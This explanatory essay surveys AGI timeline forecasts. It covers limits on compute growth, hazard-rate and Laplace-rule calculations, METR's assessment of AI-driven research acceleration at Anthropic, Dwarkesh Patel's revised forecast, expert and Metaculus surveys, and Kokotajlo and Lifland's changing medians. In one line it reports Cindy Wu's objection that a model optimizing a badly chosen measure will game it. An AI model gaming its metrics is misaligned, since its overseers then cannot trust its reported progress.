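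The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if developers use a larger share of the world's chips or run them for longer, but both have limits. If one developer's computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, the developer's share rises by 60% a year. A developer that starts with a tenth of the world's computing power would have all of it within five years.

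Training runs should reach their maximum length sooner. Epoch AI found that leading models' training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waits can train on better chips with better methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

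Larger investments also take longer to turn into computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a developer spending under $30 million can rent chips almost at once, and that one spending up to $1 billion can buy them in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. Very large data centres and power plants, at $10 billion to $30 billion, take two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, at about $300 billion, takes four to five. A company that wants to see how its current model performs before paying for the next expansion therefore has to wait longer each time. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has already cost $35 billion.

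None of this has stopped the leading companies yet. Epoch AI reports that an internal OpenAI forecast puts the company's data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt, Epoch AI expects the companies' total computing power to keep growing fourfold a year for about one more year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

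Those rates can't last. Twelve gigawatts growing 2.5-fold a year would reach nearly 190 by the end of 2030, about 40% of average US electricity use today. For one company, $50 billion tripling each year would reach $4 trillion in 2030, roughly an eighth of today's US GDP. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. That growth helps developers finance their expansion, but revenue can't outgrow the economy for long either.

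Patel was therefore probably right that the growth must slow. But the limits take effect at different times between about 2027 and the early 2030s, which suggests that it will slow gradually rather than suddenly.

### How much slower growth would lower the hazard rate

A slowdown in the growth of training compute lowers the hazard rate only if progress depends on compute. Suppose the milestone needs some unknown amount of training compute, and each further doubling is equally likely to be the one that suffices. The hazard rate for a year then depends on how many doublings occur in that year. If fivefold annual growth in compute gives a hazard rate of 12% a year, then 2.5-fold growth, the present rate for chips, gives 7%. The hazard rate drops to 3% only if growth slows to about 1.5-fold a year.

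Better algorithms make the drop smaller. Suppose they triple what developers get from a given amount of compute each year. With training compute now growing fivefold a year, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) grows fifteenfold. If that corresponds to a 12% hazard rate, slowing training compute growth to 2.5-fold a year lowers the hazard rate only to 9%, and slowing it to 1.5-fold lowers it to 7%. To reach 3%, effective compute would have to grow less than twofold a year.

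Patel's argument therefore supports only a moderate decline unless researchers will already have found the easy algorithmic improvements, which is his second premise. If they have, the chance per year could fall sharply, but he offered much less evidence for this premise than for the limits on chips and power. Researchers will also still have all the chips that developers bought before the slowdown, and can use them to run experiments.

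### What failure teaches

The hazard rate can fall even if progress doesn't slow down, because a long run of failures is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether AGI is an easy problem, with a constant 20% chance of success each year, or a hard one, with a constant 2% chance, and considers the two equally likely. The hazard rate starts at 11%. After five years without success, the forecaster gives the easy case only a 27% chance, and the hazard rate is 6.8%. After ten years it is 4.1%.

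The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version for someone who starts with no idea of the chance at all. If every possible success rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after n failures and no successes the chance of success on the next try is

1 ÷ (n + 2).

Counting each year from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, gives 70 failures by the end of 2025. The rule then gives a chance of 1 in 72 (1.4%) for 2026 and, after five more failures, 1 in 77 (1.3%) for 2031. The drop is small because five failures add little to 70. The rule puts the median at the end of 2096, because the median remaining wait is always about as long as the wait so far.

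The starting date matters far more than the formula. If the count begins in 2018, the year of GPT-1, because earlier programs were too different to be informative, there have been eight failures. The hazard rate is 10% in 2026, 6.7% in 2031 and 5% in 2036, and the median is the end of 2034. Laplace's rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying, which is implausibly high for AGI in 1956.

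Tom Davidson tried to fix this in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. (It is the model mentioned earlier that gives only a 20% chance by 2100.) He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on how long comparably ambitious research projects have taken. If that chance is 1 in m, the chance after n failures is

1 ÷ (m + n).

With m at 300, which he considered a reasonable central value, seventy failures lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A lower starting chance falls by a smaller proportion after the same number of failures.

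Davidson also considered counting tries in units other than years, such as each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. A year in which that compute grows fivefold contains about 162 tries, compared with about 92 for 2.5-fold growth and about 41 for 1.5-fold growth. This connects the argument from failure to the argument from compute, because if growth slows after 2030, each calendar year contains fewer tries, and each try follows a longer record of failure.

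Both effects lower the hazard rate. But the method assumes that the forecaster knows only how many tries have failed, and by late 2026 there was also a good deal of direct evidence about how fast the research was going.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, progress needn't slow when compute growth does. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent the period between 12 August and 29 October inside Anthropic, putting in as much work as roughly 2.5 full-time staff would. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI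 use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let the team use its models free of charge.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. The team compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains, the scores covered models that Anthropic never released, and for those METR used the date on which most employees got access. These models made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old speed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

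Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. From this and non-public evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 is 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow in the comparison period, before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's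 two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability had already accelerated around the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and the same caution applies to METR's figure.

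The cause of the acceleration matters for Patel's argument about compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. The employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

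*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the figures of twelve times and two times could both be right. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. The growth of training compute hasn't sped up, so for capabilities to grow twice as fast, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would now have to improve three times as fast, and if two thirds, 2.5 times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times the labour, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas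 sooner.

The same model can support optimism or pessimism about the 2030s. Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation, with each speedup leading to the next, gives superintelligence within a year. But if tripling output takes nine times the labour, and later ideas are harder to find, a company whose compute stops growing may gain less and less from adding AI labour. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning.

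The redactions go well beyond that passage. METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR's own staff were uncertain about much of the redacted evidence because it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic's models were mostly helping people do research faster.

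In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Lifland and colleagues named this assessment as the biggest reason for moving their own dates forward.

If the chance of arrival depends on how much progress developers make and not on the calendar, a year of research at twice the old speed carries the same chance as two years at the old speed. By this rough calculation, a 12% hazard rate would become 1 − 0.88², or 23%. It would be 15% at 1.3 times the old speed and 32% at three times. Doubling the speed would also raise the 3% rate after 2030 to about 6%. Faster research therefore raises the chance in every year, but it doesn't remove the drop at the end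 of the decade unless it also gets around the shortage of compute.

### Patel's change of view

Eight days after METR published its assessment, Patel announced that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects automated AI research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, plausibly as early as 2027.

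He cites METR's result and two companies' reports on their own work. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence than METR's result because it measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much they get out of it.

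Progress in mathematics seems to have influenced Patel most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks these missing abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, while AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works. AI that could work through thousands of well-defined ideas would be enormously valuable to those companies. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas believes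 people could have invented it two years earlier, since the main ingredients were already known.

On 24 November, Patel answered several objections from readers. One commenter, who used AI at work every day, wrote that he was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, but said his forecast only requires AI to be good at AI research, which would then produce systems that are good at other work. A year of automated research might bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

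Cindy Wu objected on X that before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define one worth improving, which she considers most of the work of building AGI. A model that optimizes a badly chosen measure will game it. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that methods invented for one narrow test have often worked widely. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming.

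Wu had also argued that much of AI progress comes from good data. Patel had commissioned a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can make these improvements without expertise in any other subject, so Patel expects AIs that do research to be able to make them too.

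His answer is convincing for the early part of training, which is measured by how well a model predicts text. It is less convincing for learning a job by doing it, the ability he cared about in 2025. An AI video editor's success depends on whether Patel likes the result after six months, and none of his proposed tests measures that. The new video game comes closest, but a game provides a score, which a client mostly doesn't. If automated researchers improve only what they can measure quickly, they may become superhuman at research and still take years to produce an AI that is a good employee.

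If "expect" in Patel's new forecast means a 70% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, for instance, only 30% is left for all later years and "never", so the yearly probability can't average more than 3% over the following decade, however high the hazard rate is. If 2031 begins without superintelligence, either automated research didn't speed itself up as he predicted, or it ran short of compute or good measures. Both would be reasons to lower the hazard rate for the years that follow.

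## What surveys of experts show about width and wording

Patel's forecasts are one person's, while surveys put the same kind of question to hundreds or thousands of people. The better surveys ask each person for several points on their distribution instead of a single year, which gives some idea of how wide informed people's timelines are. Surveys also show how much answers depend on wording. In the largest survey of AI researchers, two changes to the question should have made little or no difference, but one came with a 17-year gap between median answers and the other with a 69-year gap.

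### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and various co-authors ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 people, 21% of those contacted, replied to the first survey. For the third, Grace and her colleagues expanded the search from two publication venues to six and offered each respondent $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

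Every round included two very broad milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions tell respondents to think about whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. The pooled forecasts were as follows:

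| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 10% date was two years later in 2023 than in 2016, even though the median was 14 years earlier, so the early part of the distribution had become steeper.

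The gap between the two milestones is harder to explain. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was even larger in the two earlier rounds.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to go. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have pushed their dates back. Others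 may have considered physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or thought about adoption despite instructions not to.

The researchers also ran a cleaner experiment within each question by randomly assigning respondents one of two forms. Half saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and filled in the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probability of arrival by each one. A person with a settled timeline distribution would describe the same curve on either form. But for all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who filled in years and 34 years away among people who filled in probabilities. Since the assignment was random, the wording must be responsible for nearly all of the difference.

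One possible reason is that people take the printed dates as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years on the form (the dates for the all-tasks question) may assume that the answer lies in that range and keep the early probabilities low. The survey results can't confirm this or show which form produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight. The published median of 2047, 24 years from the survey date, falls between the medians for the two halves of the sample.

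### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three numbers, and analysts derived a probability distribution from them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines which steps in that analysis affect the result.

Suppose a respondent gives the milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These were the median answers about all tasks among people who filled in years.) To turn these three points into a smooth curve, the analyst first chooses a family of curves. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long right tail, much like a lognormal. A computer adjusts the curve's shape and scale to minimize the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three points. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points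 exactly. In this case, a gamma curve through the first two points reaches about 88% after 50 years instead of 90%, which is close enough. The analyst can then read off a probability for any year, including years the respondent never considered.

Some of the fits are much worse. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The two points look close on a graph, but the respondent had allowed a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait and the curve allowed one in 5,000. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He tried an error measure that heavily penalizes such false certainty, and he also tried his own "flexible" curves, which pass through all three points exactly. (The method behind them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.) Neither changed the pooled forecast much, perhaps because most of the original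 fits were acceptable.

The next step, pooling the respondents' answers, matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all respondents' cumulative probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Averaging years rather than probabilities doesn't work, because the researchers entered "never" as 100 million years, and a few such answers outweigh all the others. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. It pools 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But the geometric mean fails if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

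Here are Adamczewski's results for the 2023 survey:

| Question | Curve | Pooling | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation puts the median for all occupations six years before the published 2116. The bottom row differs from the others in three ways, but its last figure must be mostly due to pooling, because the row includes all the late answers about occupations and still reaches 80% seven years before the forecast for tasks alone.

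The year 2843 is so late because some respondents give full automation almost no chance for centuries. If a quarter of a panel does this, the mean can't get much above 75% until their probabilities start to rise, even if everyone else is certain. Respondents were sharply divided about occupations, with one large group giving probabilities near zero for 2100 and another giving probabilities near 100%. The mean was not far from 50%, which was not close to either group's answers.

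### Uncertainty and disagreement in a pooled curve

A pooled curve can be wide because each person is unsure or because the people disagree. Imagine two panels of two experts, who spread their probability evenly within each decade they choose:

| Expert | Chance of arrival in the 2030s | Chance of arrival in the 2060s |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, first panel | 100% | 0% |
| Ben, first panel | 0% | 100% |
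| Cara, second panel | 50% | 50% |
| Dev, second panel | 50% | 50% |

The mean curve is the same for both panels, with half the probability in each decade. To separate the two sources of width, we can use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean date:

total variance = average variance within individuals + variance between individuals' means

Both panels have a total variance of 233 squared years, or a standard deviation of about 15 years. In Ana and Ben's panel, 8 of the 233 come from their own uncertainty and 225 from the 30 years between their mean dates. In Cara and Dev's panel, all 233 come from their own uncertainty. A planner who sees only the pooled curve can't tell these panels apart. The difference matters because finding out whether Ana or Ben has the better argument would settle which decade to expect, while Cara and Dev have no such disagreement to resolve.

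Pooling forecasts by the median can produce a much narrower distribution than pooling by the mean. Suppose that Eve, who is certain the milestone will come in the 2040s, joins Ana and Ben. The mean curve now reaches 20% at the start of 2036 and 80% at the start of 2064. The median curve is the same as Eve's, because her probability is the median of the three in every year. It reaches 20% in 2042 and 80% in 2048. The range between 20% and 80% is therefore 28 years by the mean and 6 years by the median. This is an extreme case, but the median also produced the more concentrated distribution for every milestone Adamczewski plotted.

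In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed experts' forecasts on a wide range of AI questions and found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. Ord argues that disagreement among experts is a reason to hold a broad distribution oneself.

AI researchers may not realize how much they disagree. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the middle 70% of respondents gave probabilities from 4% to 75% that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 20 years. Yet when asked how much their view of the timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

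### Two dates instead of a median

Adamczewski wants people to summarize the survey by the 20% and 80% dates from his combined forecast instead of by a median year. In that forecast, experts think full automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. Giving two dates at least reminds readers that the forecast is a distribution.

He merged the questions because people were already choosing between them. He checked twenty articles that cite the survey and found seven that gave a date for at least one milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. He argues that if readers remember one result, it should draw on both questions.

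No respondent answered the question that the merged result describes, and weighting tasks and occupations equally is a choice. Someone who thinks the preliminary questions about particular jobs distorted the occupation answers has good reason to leave those answers out, which would make the dates much earlier.

A more serious objection is that median pooling leaves out much of the experts' disagreement, though readers will probably take 2048 to 2103 as the range of expert opinion. For 2048, a quarter of the experts' curves were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski considers this spread important and includes it in his longer summary, but not in the short one. He also has "very low" confidence that median pooling is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one pools years or probabilities.

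The 20% date may also mislead people who need to prepare early. A one-in-five chance of full automation before 2048 is large, but they may ignore it if it is called "unlikely". For the question about tasks alone, with answers pooled by the mean, the 20% date was 2031. Two dates are still better than one, but these two depend heavily on the analyst's choices, so anyone who quotes them should also state the question and the pooling method.

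### LEAP and its conditional median

LEAP, the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, is newer and surveys its members every month. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records from earlier forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median year for AGI.

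The definition requires a commercially available AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, sets the standard at the median paid worker on more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks. An AI could meet either standard years before it could do every task, as the Grace survey's definition requires.

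The 2050 figure comes with a condition. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. The experts' median answer was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and these had a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To remove the assumption, we multiply by 0.8:

| End of year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
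|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is around 2057 by interpolation. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, "a 50% chance of AGI by 2050" overstates the experts' prediction by about ten percentage points.

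The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. If AGI arrives in 2040 but half the panel does not call it AGI until 2043, the correct answer is 2043. A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A reader who looks only at the footnote will attach 2050 to the wrong milestone.

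Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier conditional median, 2047. They also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Their median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Despite these earlier dates, superforecasters expected AI to have slightly less impact on society by 2040 than the experts did.

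Who takes part in a survey can matter more than any of this. Forecasters who signed up for the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median, even though the milestone seems harder. The 2030 figure is the median of the individual forecasters' medians, so it doesn't show how wide their distributions were.

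### The Metaculus distribution

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions whenever they like, so the site gives a more current view. Its main AGI forecast is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett opened in August 2020. To count, a single system must meet several criteria. One of them, quoted in a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, is a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio.

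| Forecast as of | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

By October 2026, about 1,900 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast. Their middle 50% covered eight and a half years, with less than three years before the median and almost six after it. The median was October 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026. By October 2026, it had moved forward by more than two years since June.

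The forecast changed more between February 2025 and October 2026 than the seven-month gap between the medians suggests. The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by October 2026. When it didn't, rescaling the remaining 75% would by itself have moved the median to around 2033. The actual median was more than two years earlier, so either other news must have shortened members' timelines or newer members have shorter ones.

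Wording matters on Metaculus too. The site has a second question, about a "weakly general" AI system, and its median in the same October snapshot was September 2027. The two questions had largely similar numbers of forecasters, but their medians were three years apart.

The Metaculus and LEAP ranges don't overlap. Metaculus puts 75% of the probability before November 2036, while the LEAP experts' 25% date is 2039, even assuming AGI arrives this century. The definitions differ, and the LEAP survey closed about five months before the latest Metaculus figures. But a reader who saw only one group's range would not have known that the other's was possible. A distribution pooled from one group measures the spread of views within that group, so someone who needs to know how much informed people disagree has to compare several groups.

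### Whether respondents have a distribution in mind

Large samples can make survey results look more certain than they are. The published graphs of the Grace survey include a narrow 95% band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely the sample measures average opinion, so it narrows as more people reply. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

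The sample could also be unrepresentative. Most of the people Grace and colleagues contacted didn't reply, although a check found no sign of a large bias. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so even a balanced survey would give a different median if the field's make-up changed. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that both experts and superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress over the past 18 months.

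More basically, people may not have a timeline distribution until someone asks for one. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, as if a milestone could be less likely to have arrived by 2043 than by 2033. Some of these were surely mistakes. The framing effect is harder to dismiss, because it affected the whole sample and had appeared in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues also point to a related experiment on existential risk from AI, in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but a twofold difference in their expected wait is still large. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" and refuse to pool it, but he pools it because he thinks people need a usable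 summary.

LEAP, by contrast, offers some evidence that forecasts are stable. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists predicted how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. After nine months, 74% of participants were within one level of their first forecast. But one level is a wide margin, and the question was worded the same way both times. Among experts who took part in both waves, the average forecast rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

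People can give stable answers to one wording and still answer another differently. Each respondent in the Grace survey filled in only one of two randomly assigned forms. Comparing the two groups shows that the wording changes the average answer, but not whether everyone would shift somewhat or a few people would shift a lot. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both forms, several weeks apart, and compare each person's two curves.

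## Published forecasts followed from year to year

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have been stating their AGI medians for years. These forecasts show how one person's view changes with the news, which a survey of thousands of people shows little about. In January 2026 AI Futures Project collected the medians, along with the reasons the two men gave for changing them. The last row below applies a shift of about a year and a half, taken from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

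| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
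| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early figures are partly guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the project later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the 30% to 40%, which the project converted to "about 2050". A rise of ten percentage points for one date therefore moved the table's figure 20 years earlier. The drop to 2030 in November 2020 is even harder to interpret, because Kokotajlo was then forecasting a "point of no return" and not AGI itself. The project gives no reason for that drop, which ties with the previous one as the largest since 2018.

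Kokotajlo's later changes are better documented. His median fell from 2029 to 2027 in 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, and stayed at 2027 for two years. But a median should move later as years pass without the milestone, unless the news is encouraging. With the sigma of 0.8 used earlier, someone whose median was mid-2027 at the start of 2023 would have moved it to spring 2028 two years later if they had learned only that the milestone hadn't arrived. So either Kokotajlo found the news from those two years mildly encouraging, or he was repeating his earlier forecast without updating it.

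In February 2025 he moved his forecast to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and then added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. He suspected that the slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, had already influenced his intuitions.

Kokotajlo moved his median later, to the end of 2029, in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen decent arguments that 2025 could be a very fast year, in which AI might already manage eight-hour programming tasks half the time. There had been no such jump, although the length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

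Lifland's forecast started much further out, with a median of 2060 in 2021. He held roughly Holden Karnofsky's view because he thought people who go into AI safety tend to be those who already expect AGI soon. He moved to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines, which is weak evidence about AI. He moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the group's own forecasting model after outside critics found mistakes in it.

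The gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three years in April 2025. By then they had been working on the same project for over a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

### Why the scenario was set in 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now explains, in a note added in November 2025, that 2027 was the team's modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

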